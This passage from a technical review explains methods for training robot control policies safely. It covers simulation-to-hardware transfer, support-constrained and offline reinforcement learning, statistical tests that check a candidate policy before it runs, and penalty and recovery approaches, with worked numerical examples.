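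SPiDR was tested on two robots. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a target without hitting obstacles, and the cost of a collision grew with the car's kinetic energy. A Unitree Go1 quadruped had to follow walking commands. It incurred a cost of 1 at every step in which any joint entered the outermost quarter of its range, because extreme joint angles can make the legs strike each other. Each policy was trained only in simulation, then run for five trials on the car or ten on the quadruped. SPiDR stayed within the cost budget on both robots. Ordinary domain randomization met the budgets in simulation but greatly exceeded them on the hardware.

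Despite its extra caution, SPiDR earned about as much reward as domain randomization on the quadruped, and more on the car because the less cautious policies often overshot the target. The quadruped completed every trial without falling when trained with SPiDR, but with RAMU, an earlier method designed to withstand model errors, it followed commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the others. This comparison favors SPiDR because RAMU was trained in a single simulator without randomization. A fairer comparison is with training on a smaller budget and keeping the difference as a safety margin. On the race car, this failed even with a simulated budget of zero because the algorithm could not find a policy that met it.

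Choosing $\lambda$ is the least settled part of the method because the right value depends on the unknown mismatch. As and colleagues advise starting with a value large enough to make the penalty comparable to the cost, running that policy on the real robot, and lowering $\lambda$ until the measured cost comes close to the budget. On the race car they tested values between 45 and 65, and even the lowest met the budget. If the starting value is high enough, the first run is safe. The later runs are cautious trial and error on the robot, since each tests a slightly less conservative policy whose real cost is unknown.

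### Keeping simulated practice within possible behaviour

SPiDR trains a policy from scratch in simulation. Many robots, especially arms, already have a policy that was trained on recorded demonstrations and works on the hardware, but is slow or clumsy. Further training in simulation could improve this policy, but it could also teach it behaviour that works only in simulation.

Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, illustrate the danger with an arm that has to reach a light bulb. A barrier blocks the direct path, and the demonstrations go around it. The simulator does not contain the barrier, so unrestricted training produces a policy that takes the direct path, and the real arm would hit the barrier. A similar problem occurred with a robot hand that had to push a ball into a goal. In simulation, the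 unrestricted policy learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball, and it scored in 91% of attempts. On the real robot it scored in 20%, with a motion that the researchers consider unsafe for the hardware.

A common safeguard is to penalise the policy for departing from the demonstrations. The strength of the penalty is hard to set, because a weak one still permits shortcuts and a strong one preserves the demonstrators' slowness and mistakes. Yu and colleagues restrict the set of possible actions instead. The **support** of the original policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the set of actions it can produce in a given situation, including those it rarely chooses. Support-constrained reinforcement learning solves

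$$\max_{\pi}\;J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{supp}(\pi)\subseteq\mathrm{supp}(\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

The new policy is allowed to choose a fast motion every time, even if that motion was rare in the demonstrations, but it cannot use motions that were never demonstrated. In the light-bulb example, it can combine the quickest parts of several demonstrated routes around the barrier, but it cannot go through the barrier.

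SCORE keeps the robot's actions within the support of the original policy, which is the set of actions that policy can produce. The original policy is a generative network that turns an observation $o$ and a random vector $z$ into an action $a=\pi_{\text{base}}(o,z)$, so different values of $z$ produce different actions for the same observation. SCORE freezes this network and trains a small second policy in simulation to choose $z$ instead of drawing it at random. Every action then comes from the original network, whatever the second policy learns. The standard version of SCORE also adds a small correction to each action for precision, so it can leave the support slightly.

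Yu and colleagues tested it on eight tasks with a robot arm and a four-fingered hand, including pouring, placing a plate in a rack and picking up a credit card. People had recorded 890 demonstrations by remote control. The comparison included FPO, which updates the original policy without restriction; a version of RialTo, which penalises departures from the demonstrations; and residual learning, which adds a bounded correction to each of the original policy's actions. They ran each method for about 120 attempts on the real robot.

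| Method | Average success in simulation | Average success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| FPO | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| RialTo | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| Residual learning | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| SCORE without the correction | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| SCORE | 76.2% | 89.9% |

The original policy did badly in simulation because the simulated tasks were deliberately harder, with randomized objects and disturbances. FPO and RialTo made the policy much better in simulation but worse in reality. Some of their failures were hazardous. FPO pulled the light-bulb stand off the table, and in the ball task RialTo dragged the fingers across the table and damaged one of them. SCORE finished the tasks 37% faster on average than the original policy.

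These results are mainly evidence of competence, because Yu and colleagues measured success and speed, not contact forces or damage. Kim and colleagues argue that reliable performance counts as evidence of safety only when researchers tie it to a reduction in some hazard. The constraint confines SCORE to actions that the original network can generate, but in a situation unlike any in the demonstrations, the network may generate actions that no person showed it. The formal argument also assumes that physically possible policies rank in the same order in simulation as in reality.

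How much a policy improved in simulation depended on the motions it already knew. A policy trained to grasp bottles learned in simulation to pick up a carrot, and its success on the robot rose from 22% to 67%, because the way it pinched bottle necks also suited the carrot. A policy trained to grasp cups had no such pinch and failed. Demonstrations that included mistakes and recoveries gave the policy more motions to build on. In a task that required pinching a cube, 40 such demonstrations did not improve the original policy, but SCORE's success rose to 100%, compared with 40% when the demonstrations were flawless.

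### An intermediate laboratory stage

An earlier approach, *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren et al., 2022), added a training stage between the simulator and the real world, inspired by the test tracks engineers use for cars. The robot first learned to navigate in a wide variety of simulated rooms, then continued training in a "Lab" stage whose rooms resembled its destination. In the experiments, the Lab was a more realistic simulator. A backup policy, trained in the first stage, overrode any action that it predicted would lead to a collision, which reduced safety violations during Lab training by between 4% and 77% compared with earlier methods.

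The Lab stage also produced a statistical certificate, with lower bounds of 70% to 90% on expected performance and safety in new rooms. Hsu and colleagues then tested a quadruped three times in each of ten real indoor spaces. The certificate applies only if the real rooms come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms, so it depends on how realistic the Lab is, much as SPiDR depends on its simulators.

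### The case for and against zero-shot transfer

Supporters of zero-shot transfer can point out that it removes most of the causes of damage in refinement and the need for a person to keep resetting the robot. There is also evidence that caution learned in simulation can survive the transfer. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a small wheeled robot, the Clearpath Jackal, ran 500 real trials with a policy trained to limit its worst outcomes as well as its average ones. Its success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% in the real trials, but its safety rate stayed at about 99%. The laboratory had the same layout as the simulation, so the test was easier than it would have been in an unfamiliar building.

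Zero-shot transfer does not remove the risk of the first run. The robot whose finger RialTo damaged and the race car that exceeded its budget were both running finished policies that nobody had yet tried on hardware. The risk is much smaller than in hours of exploration, but the robot still needs some protection when the policy first runs.

Critics also object that a policy prepared for every simulator is too cautious for the robot it ends up on. He and Xu consider training for the worst cases worthwhile when the target is unknown and failure would be serious, but think it sacrifices performance needlessly otherwise. SPiDR's results suggest that the loss of performance can be small, though As and colleagues accept that their penalty may keep a robot out of rewarding situations that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation. Because the robot never tries these situations, it cannot learn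 that they are safe.

The objection is strongest for tasks that simulators represent badly. He and Xu report a 2018 experiment in which an arm learned to handle cloth in randomized simulators. It succeeded in about 90% of attempts at the easiest task, but only 40% when folding diagonally and 47% when hanging the cloth up. They conclude that more randomization has done the least to narrow this kind of gap. A fixed policy that fails on a particular fabric will also keep failing in the same way. Policies that adapt to recent movements only partly solve this, because they train only on variations that someone programmed into the simulator.

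Engineers can correct the simulator with measurements from the robot. ASAP, a method described by He and Xu, records a humanoid's real movements, learns how they differ from the simulated ones, and trains the policy further in the corrected simulator. The robot has to move to supply the data, but it can use its existing policy instead of exploring. This works for errors that show up in the recordings, but it cannot reveal what would happen during a more extreme movement that the robot has never made.

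If the robot already performs well enough, this loss matters little, and zero-shot transfer with a cautious policy is probably the safest choice. When the task requires better performance than training in simulation can provide, the robot must do some learning on hardware. The cautious policy is still useful then, since Wendl and colleagues start exploration from a similar prior policy.

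## Learning from recorded data and testing a policy before it runs

**Offline reinforcement learning** trains a policy on recordings of past behaviour, such as demonstrations, logs of an older policy and failed attempts, without new trials on the robot. Bad policies that arise during training do no harm because the robot never runs them, but the finished policy can still be unsafe when the robot runs it.

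### Why untried actions look too good

The simplest way to use recordings is imitation, which trains a policy to repeat the recorded actions, including the slow and mistaken ones. To do better, an algorithm has to work out which actions were worth repeating. An ordinary off-policy critic learns this by moving each rating towards a target:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The recording contains the state $s$, the action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, but not the next action $a'$. The algorithm chooses $a'$ by searching all possible actions for the one that the critic rates highest, and nobody may ever have tried that action in $s'$.

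Suppose an arm is putting a cup on a shelf and gets a reward only at the end. In the recordings, people always finish with a slow movement, which is worth 10. The critic assigns a value of 14 to a fast swing, which would actually spill the cup and earn nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the step before becomes 13.9 instead of 9.9, and for the step before that 13.7 instead of 9.8. The overestimate spreads to earlier steps, and the policy learns to move toward the position from which it can swing. Trying the swing would correct the estimate, but further training on the same recordings may not, because none of them contains it.

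Pessimistic methods deliberately lower the ratings of actions that the recordings do not contain. If the swing's rating drops below 10, the policy chooses the slow movement. The price is that an untried movement that really is better gets the same treatment. Other methods penalise the policy for departing from the recorded behaviour. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, write the goal as

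$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the policy that produced the recordings, $D$ measures how far the new policy departs from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For the most common choice of $D$, the solution is

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(A(s,a)/\beta\big).$$

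The **advantage** $A(s,a)$ is how much better an action is than the reference policy's average in that state. Suppose the recordings contain the slow movement 90% of the time and a slightly quicker one 10% of the time, with advantages of 0 and 2. The new policy chooses the quicker movement 45% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 86% of the time with $\beta=0.5$. The swing's probability stays at zero however highly the critic rates it, because the weight from its advantage is multiplied by its recorded probability, which is zero.

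This protection is incomplete because a neural network only approximates the formula and can still give some probability to actions that are not in the recordings. With a small $\beta$, the critic's errors can also determine which rare actions the policy favors. If the recordings include collisions, a policy that stays close to the data can still repeat the actions that caused them.

### The batch cycle

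One round of offline training is limited by what the recordings contain. To improve the policy further, engineers run a fixed policy on the robot, record the results, stop, and retrain offline on everything recorded so far. They then run the new policy to collect the next batch and repeat the cycle.

Batch learning differs from online learning mainly in how many policies the robot tries. The Go2 in shoes went through 117 updates in ten minutes, so nobody could have inspected each one. A batch cycle may produce two or three new policies in total, and people can examine each one, test it in a simulator or reject it before it runs. Some groups use batches for reasons other than safety. Amin and colleagues say they chose them for convenience and regard continuous updating as a promising next step.

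### RL-100

*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the cycle to eight tasks with robot arms: pushing a T-shaped block into a slot, bowling, pouring, folding a towel, unscrewing a nut, placing an orange half on a juicer, removing the squeezed half, and folding a cardboard box. People first demonstrated each task by remote control, and the policy learned to imitate them. The policy then went through the offline cycle, followed by a short period of online learning.

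In each round of the cycle, the algorithm trains a cautious critic and a model that predicts the next state. It then improves the policy with PPO's clipped objective, which removes the incentive to change the probability of a recorded action by more than a set proportion in one update. Lei and colleagues found that repeating such updates can still push the policy towards actions with little support in the data, and that performance then collapses. They therefore added a check. The algorithm runs the candidate policy $\pi$ inside the learned model $\hat T$ and adds up the critic's ratings:

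$$\hat J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim(\hat T,\pi)}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}Q(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The algorithm accepts the update only if this total is at least 5% better than the current policy's. After the accepted updates, the robot runs the improved policy to collect more data. The algorithm then retrains a policy by imitation on the enlarged dataset, which keeps it close to behaviour the robot has carried out.

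The average results for one task were:

| Stage | Real episodes | Hours | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and imitation | 126 | 1.9 | 67.8% |
| Offline cycle | 572 | 6.8 | 91.8% |
| Online learning | 403 | 5.3 | 100% |

The offline cycle produced three-quarters of the improvement. Removing the last failures still took more than five hours of trial and error on the robot. Lei and colleagues describe this stage as the most resource-intensive because of tuning, resets and approvals. The finished policies succeeded in all 1,000 test episodes, and the juicing robot served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure. For most tasks, each version of the policy ran 50 test episodes. A policy that fails 5.8% of the time would have a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding 50 times in a row, so the results for a single task are weaker evidence of reliability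 than the combined total.

These figures measure task success and do not count accidents. In seven of the tasks, an episode that a person stopped for safety earned no success reward, just like one that ran out of time. The reward included a penalty for jerky movement, which should reduce wear, but did not distinguish a harmless failure from a damaging one. This matters in the block-pushing task, where forcing the block into the slot the wrong way round could break the arm's tool.

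The check before each update predicts reward, not safety cost. It also learns from the same recordings as the policy, so it has the same weakness as a safety critic trained in the policy's own simulator. It helps reject updates that look bad, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the chance of accepting a dangerous one.

### π*0.6 and Recap

The robotics company Physical Intelligence used a similar cycle for $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a vision-language-action model (a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions). In its training method, Recap, a person marks each recorded episode as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step and a large negative number for a failure, and a value network learns to predict the total reward from each moment to the end of the episode. The network learns from what followed in the recordings, so Recap never rates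 untried actions or searches for a highest-rated one. Amin and colleagues accept that an off-policy critic could in principle do better, but found their version simple and highly reliable.

Recap then compares the network's predictions 50 steps apart. If the network predicts 300 more steps to success at one moment and 230 more 50 steps later, the robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50, an advantage of 20. Recap labels the actions with the highest advantages as positive, usually about 40% of those from the robot's own attempts, and the rest as negative. The policy learns to reproduce all of them, with the label as an extra input. When the policy runs on the robot, the label is always "positive", so it reproduces the kind of actions that were labeled positive. People can also take over during an attempt, and Recap always labels their corrections as positive.

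A setting applied when the policy runs can exaggerate the difference between the labelled and unlabelled behaviour. Amin and colleagues keep this setting moderate, because high values push the actions to the edge of what the policy has learned and can make the arms move too aggressively. They also start each round of training from the original pretrained model, which keeps the policy from drifting over several rounds.

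The robot had two arms and worked on three kinds of task: making espresso with a professional machine, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes.

- For T-shirts and shorts, each of two rounds used 300 attempts on four robots. With a limit of 200 seconds per attempt, that is at most about 17 robot-hours a round. The number of items folded per hour rose by 50%.
- For boxes, each round used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human corrections. With a limit of ten minutes per attempt, this could take up to 160 robot-hours. The number of boxes assembled per hour doubled after two rounds.
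- In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

The final policies succeeded in at least 90% of attempts at every task except folding varied laundry. On that task and on espresso, learning from the robot's own attempts more than doubled the output per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. As with RL-100, this is strong evidence that offline training can improve a policy that already works, but weak evidence about harm. The failure rate doesn't separate slow attempts from those in which the robot dropped the coffee machine's filter holder or spilled coffee.

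### The first run of each new policy

Offline training lets engineers choose when to try a new policy, but they still can't be sure what will happen on the first run. The recordings show only what happened under earlier policies, and a new policy may combine familiar actions in a new order and reach a position that no recording contains. Neither the critic nor the policy has been trained on data from that position.

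The box-assembly task shows that the result is hard to predict. After the first round of Recap, a larger share of the robot's attempts succeeded, but it assembled fewer boxes per hour. After the second round, it assembled more per hour than it had originally. The initial slowdown was not dangerous, but there was no sign of it during offline training, and a change towards faster or rougher movement could also occur without warning.

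Sometimes the only safe choice is not to run the policy. Lei and colleagues trained a faster version of each policy, which computes an action in one step instead of ten. When the arm removed the squeezed orange from the narrow juicer, its commanded position could jump between pushing and grasping. The faster version made these jumps worse, so they did not test it on that task.

### Judging a candidate from the old policy's data

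In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed a statistical test called **high-confidence policy improvement**. It uses recordings of the current policy to calculate a lower bound on the performance of a candidate policy that has never run. The candidate replaces the current policy only if the bound exceeds a threshold. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) extends the idea to an unlimited series of updates with a method called **Dejavu**. A simulator produces the candidates, while a policy already known to be safe keeps running and supplies the recordings.

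Both versions rely on **importance weights**, which correct for how much more or less often the candidate would choose the recorded actions than the current policy did. Suppose a robot never touches an obstacle when it passes on the left, but touches it one time in ten when it passes on the right. The current policy goes right 20% of the time, and the candidate would go right 40% of the time. In 1,000 recorded episodes, the robot goes right about 200 times and touches the obstacle 20 times. The candidate would go right twice as often, so each touch gets a weight of 2. The weighted total is 40, or 0.04 per episode, which is the candidate's true expected number of touches per episode.

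For a task with many steps, the weight is a product of ratios, one for each decision up to step $t$:

$$\rho_{0:t}=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)},\qquad J_C(\tilde\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\rho_{0:t}\,c_t\Big].$$

Here $\tilde\pi$ is the candidate, $\pi$ is the current policy, $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, and $J_C$ is the expected total cost, with later costs discounted. The robot's physics does not appear in the weights because, given the recorded state and action, the probability of the next state is the same under both policies and cancels. The test therefore needs no model of the robot. A poor simulator may produce candidates that fail the test or need more data to pass, but it cannot raise the probability of passing an unsafe candidate above the test's stated error rate.

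The current safe policy must have some chance of taking every action that the candidate policy might take. If it always takes the same action in a given state, its data provide no evidence about the alternatives, so it has to keep some randomness in its actions while it collects the data.

### Long tasks and the clip

The weights become unstable when a task has many steps. If the candidate is only 1.1 times as likely as the current policy to take each recorded action, the weight after 100 steps is

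$$1.1^{100}\approx 13{,}800.$$

If the ratio is 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the episode's weight is less than 0.00003. At 50 decisions a second, 100 steps take two seconds. A handful of recorded episodes can therefore dominate the average, while most contribute almost nothing. If an unsafe step falls in an episode with a weight of 13,800, it adds 13.8 to the average cost over 1,000 episodes.

Ratios above and below one partly cancel in practice, but the spread of their product still grows with the length of the task. Dejavu's example training procedure penalises candidates for differing from the current policy, which keeps the ratios close to one. Tangri and Calliess calculate that a very small difference between the policies still gives the logarithm of each ratio a standard deviation of 0.045. If the steps vary independently, the sum of the logarithms has a standard deviation of 0.45 after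 100 steps and 1.4 after 1,000. The latter corresponds to a factor of about four in the product.

Dejavu also limits the weight directly by replacing any cumulative weight above a maximum (about 2.7 in the experiments) with that maximum. This **clip** keeps every episode's weighted cost within a known range, as the statistical test requires. But it can only lower the estimated cost, so it makes a candidate look safer than it is. The guarantee assumes that no weight reaches the maximum.

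Tangri and Calliess provide a way to check this. The average weight is 1 without a clip, so any shortfall shows how much the clip has removed. The average was 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 in their three benchmarks, so the assumption was false in all three and the formal guarantee did not strictly apply. They also prove a limit on the resulting error. If the average weight were 0.80 at every step of the first benchmark, the test could miss a cost of up to 20, when the allowed cost was 5. That error is too large to dismiss, although it would reach 20 only if all the missing weight fell on unsafe steps.

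### Betting against the cost limit

The estimate from a finite set of recordings may be too low by chance, so Dejavu needs an upper bound. It obtains one from a **betting confidence sequence**, which treats the evidence as winnings in a game. First, the test divides each episode's weighted cost by its largest possible value, giving a number $Y$ between 0 and 1. The same scaling turns the cost limit into a number $m$. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the candidate's costs are below the limit:

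$$K_n=K_{n-1}\big(1+\lambda_n(m-Y_n)\big).$$

The stake $\lambda_n$ may depend on earlier episodes but not on the current one. If the candidate's average cost is at or above the limit, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and Ville's inequality states that the chance of the capital ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. Dejavu approves the candidate when the capital reaches $1/\alpha$, so an unsafe candidate has at most an $\alpha$ chance of being approved.

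Suppose $m=0.1$, the stake is 0.5 and $\alpha=0.025$. The capital then has to reach $1/\alpha=40$. An episode with no cost ($Y=0$) multiplies the capital by 1.05, so 76 such episodes in a row are enough. An episode with $Y=0.3$ multiplies it by 0.9, which cancels the gains from about two cost-free episodes.

The word "ever" in the theorem means that an engineer using the betting method can check the results as often as desired and stop as soon as the candidate passes. With an ordinary confidence interval, an engineer who checks after every batch and stops at the first good result will approve unsafe candidates too often.

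The clip makes the test slow, because $m$ is the cost limit as a fraction of the largest possible weighted cost. In the first benchmark, the largest weighted cost is about 272 and the limit is 5, so $m$ is only 0.018. Even if every recorded episode had zero cost, the capital would take about 400 episodes to reach 40. Tangri and Calliess's lower bound on the data required is nearly 800 episodes on average for a candidate whose expected cost is half the limit, and higher for one closer to the limit.

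### One error allowance for a lifetime of updates

A robot that keeps improving will face many such tests. If each has a 5% chance of approving an unsafe candidate, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error over 14 tests is 51%. Tangri and Calliess point out this weakness in repeated high-confidence policy improvement.

Dejavu divides a single allowance among all future tests. In the simplest version, test number $k$, counting from zero, receives the fraction

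$$\eta_k=\frac{1}{(k+1)(k+2)}.$$

These fractions are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, and they add up to 1. An owner who accepts a 5% chance that any unsafe policy is ever approved gives the first test 0.025, the second 0.0083, the third 0.0042 and the fourth 0.0025. The total stays at or below 0.05 however many tests follow. Later tests are stricter. The tenth requires a capital of 2,200, compared with 40 for the first, but because capital grows by multiplication, reaching it takes only roughly twice as much data.

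Dejavu reduces this burden further by carrying a test's share of the error allowance over to the next test whenever a candidate is approved. The total remains valid because approving a safe candidate is not an error and leaves that share unused. Over consecutive approvals, the level available to each test settles at about 65% of the whole allowance instead of shrinking towards zero. When a candidate fails, Dejavu reuses the recordings for the next one, with error levels fixed before the recordings were collected.

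### Dejavu's benchmarks and its use on robots

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three problems. In the first, a simulated running robot had to move forward quickly without exceeding 3.21 metres per second. In the second, a simple robot had to reach a goal without entering any of 16 hazard zones. In the third, a learner had to cross a four-by-four grid while avoiding icy tiles. All three "production" environments, which stood in for the real world, were also simulations. They differed from the training simulators in properties such as motor strength, mass and damping, or in how reliably a move on the grid succeeded.

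Over 20 runs of each problem, Dejavu kept unsafe deployments within its total allowance of 10%, of which 2.5 percentage points covered the chance that the starting policy was unsafe. It also earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. High-confidence policy improvement barely improved its policy. SPiDR, which needs no production data for training, earned less than Dejavu, and its penalty had to suit each environment. An algorithm that learned directly in production earned the most but often exceeded the cost limit.

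Dejavu used an average of 9.57 million production steps on the running task, 8.65 million on navigation and 0.80 million on the grid. At 50 decisions a second, 9.57 million steps take about 53 hours. A policy already known to be safe takes all of these steps, so a warehouse robot could collect the data while doing its normal job. A laboratory that wants to refine a new skill has no such source of data, and RL-100 used only about 14 hours per task in total.

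Combining Dejavu with either arm-training system, RL-100 or Recap, would also take some redesign. Dejavu's guarantee holds only if nobody used the test recordings to train or select the candidate policy. RL-100 and Recap retrain on everything they record, so engineers would have to hold some recordings back. The test also requires the probability that each policy would choose each recorded action. Amin and colleagues note that models like theirs, which generate movements by gradually refining random noise, do not readily provide that probability.

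Two further assumptions are harder to meet on hardware than in a simulator: the recorded episodes must be independent, with starting positions drawn in the same way each time, and the robot's dynamics must not change. Wear can change the dynamics, as it did when the Open Ant's feet wore down. Dejavu also defines a policy as safe if its expected cost is within the limit, so an accident can still happen in any single episode.

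## Penalties, failure predictors and recovery policies

Some failures disappear only when a policy is trained on the physical robot. RL-100 needed more than five hours of online learning to remove the last of them, and a robot that explores for that long can do damage. Engineers can penalise unsafe behaviour so that the policy learns to avoid it. They can also predict when the policy is about to fail and let a separate recovery policy take over.

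### A penalty that rises with the cost

A fixed penalty for accidents is hard to choose, because its size does not reveal how many accidents to expect. The **Lagrangian method** adjusts the penalty during training. It replaces the limit on expected cost with

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\;J_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the policy's expected reward and cost per episode and $d$ is the budget. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of reward that the policy loses for each unit of cost. The algorithm improves the policy at the current value of $\lambda$, measures the cost, and then sets

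$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the robot exceeds its budget and falls when the cost is below it.

Suppose an arm clearing a table earns more reward by moving fast, but moving fast makes it bump into things. The cost budget is 5, the fast policy has a cost of 15, the step size is 0.05, and the multiplier $\lambda$ starts at zero. Each update adds $0.05\times(15-5)=0.5$ to $\lambda$. If moving fast earns 2 units of reward per unit of cost, it remains worthwhile while $\lambda$ is below 2. After four updates $\lambda$ is 2, and the fifth makes slow movement the better choice. With 20 episodes per update, the arm has by then run 100 episodes at three times its budget. The multiplier rises only when the arm exceeds the budget, so the arm has to violate the limit before it learns to slow down.

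*Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) calls the sum of the expected violations throughout training the **cost regret**. For example, if five policies in a row each exceed the budget by 10, the cost regret is 50. The final policy's cost does not include these earlier violations.

A larger step size shortens the wait but makes the multiplier overshoot. With a step size of 0.5, the first update raises $\lambda$ to 5. If the arm then moves so slowly that its cost is zero, the next two updates lower $\lambda$ to 2.5 and then 0, and fast movement scores higher again. The cost runs 15, 0, 0, 15, 0, 0. The average equals the budget of 5, but every third policy far exceeds it. Starting with a high multiplier only postpones the first violation, since $\lambda$ keeps falling until high-cost behaviour becomes worthwhile. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) found in *Recovery RL* that the starting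 value strongly affected the results, and they tuned it heavily for each task, which would require more trials on a real robot.

### Keeping each update within the budget

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proposes a method, CPO, that tries to respect the budget at every update. From the current policy $\pi_k$, it looks for a new policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;L_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_c(\pi)\le d,\qquad \bar D_{\text{KL}}(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

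$L_r$ and $L_c$ estimate the new policy's reward and cost from trials of the current one. They match the true values only to first order, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, so they become unreliable as the policy changes. The last condition therefore limits $\bar D_{\text{KL}}$, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, on average over the states visited.

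The method comes with a bound on how far one update can overshoot. If the update satisfies these conditions, the new policy's expected discounted cost is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the size of the change in expected future cost caused by the new policy's actions, in the state where that change is largest. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the allowance is about 1,400 times $\epsilon$. Suppose each fall has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and the update changes the chance of a fall by one percentage point in that state. The bound then permits about 14 falls per episode above the budget, although an episode can contain only one.

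The paper also derives an update with a stronger guarantee, but its steps are too small for practical use, so CPO approximates it. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) notes that, because of approximation errors, CPO needs extra steps to recover from violations, and these steps do not always work.

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) tested CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO on simulated legged robots, with a budget of 0.05 falls per episode. Both methods met the budget on a simple running robot that moves in a plane. On a simulated Unitree Go1, CPO settled at 0.96 falls per episode, 19 times its budget. The robot fell about 37,000 times during CPO training, more than twice as often as with unconstrained PPO. These methods seem to stay within a fall budget when staying upright is easy, but to exceed it when balance is harder and the robot most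 needs the limit.

### Predicting a failure before it happens

Both methods correct the policy after a batch of trials. A safety critic can intervene during a trial, because it predicts the risk of each proposed action. In Recovery RL, it learns to satisfy

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big],$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the robot has failed at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. A failure has a risk of 1 and ends the episode. Before a failure, the risk is the average risk at the next step, reduced by the discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$. Training on a recorded collision raises the predicted risk of the step before it, then of the step before that.

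With a discount factor of 0.9, a collision that is certain to happen in three steps has a risk of 0.73. The risk is 0.35 if the collision is ten steps away and 0.12 if it is twenty steps away. A 39% chance of a collision at the next step also gives a risk of 0.35, so the risk depends on both how likely a failure is and how soon it would happen. A discount factor of 1 would give the probability of a failure, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that high discount factors spread the predicted risk so widely that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

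The robot executes the task policy's action if its predicted risk is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$, and the recovery policy's action otherwise:

$$a_t=\begin{cases}a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t^{\text{task}})\le\varepsilon,\\[2pt] a_t^{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy takes control 11 steps before a collision that is otherwise certain to happen. It may keep control for many steps, whereas a safety filter usually changes one action at a time. The critic learns from trials in which the recovery policy can step in, so it predicts the risk that remains with the recovery policy available.

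### From reset policies to a real quadruped

*Leave no Trace* describes an early version that learns a task policy and a policy for undoing the task at the same time. Before each action, the reset policy's critic estimates the robot's chances of getting back to its starting position. If the estimate is too low, the attempt ends and the reset policy takes over. On a simulated pushing task, this halved the number of manual resets without lowering the final reward. With a single critic, the robot failed to learn the task and still needed many resets, so the main experiments combined 20 critics. The method was not tested on hardware.

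Recovery RL added a recovery policy trained to reduce predicted risk, and gave the critic examples of failure before learning began. For the navigation tasks, these examples came from steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle. In one simulated task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results, although the main experiments used 20,000. Performance dropped sharply without this preparation, while stopping updates to the critic and recovery policy during learning did much less harm.

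Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms. Using an overhead camera, the robot had to move its instrument to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Recovery RL achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method, though each method ran only three times. The ratio can improve through more successes as well as fewer collisions, so a threefold improvement does not mean that collisions fell by two-thirds.

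*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* replaced the safety critic with handwritten limits. On a Unitree A1, a balancing controller took over when the trunk was lower than 20 centimetres or higher than 30, tilted more than 15 degrees, moved sideways faster than half a metre per second, or rolled faster than a set limit. The learning algorithm subtracted one point from the reward for every step under the balancing controller, which discouraged the policy from breaching these limits.

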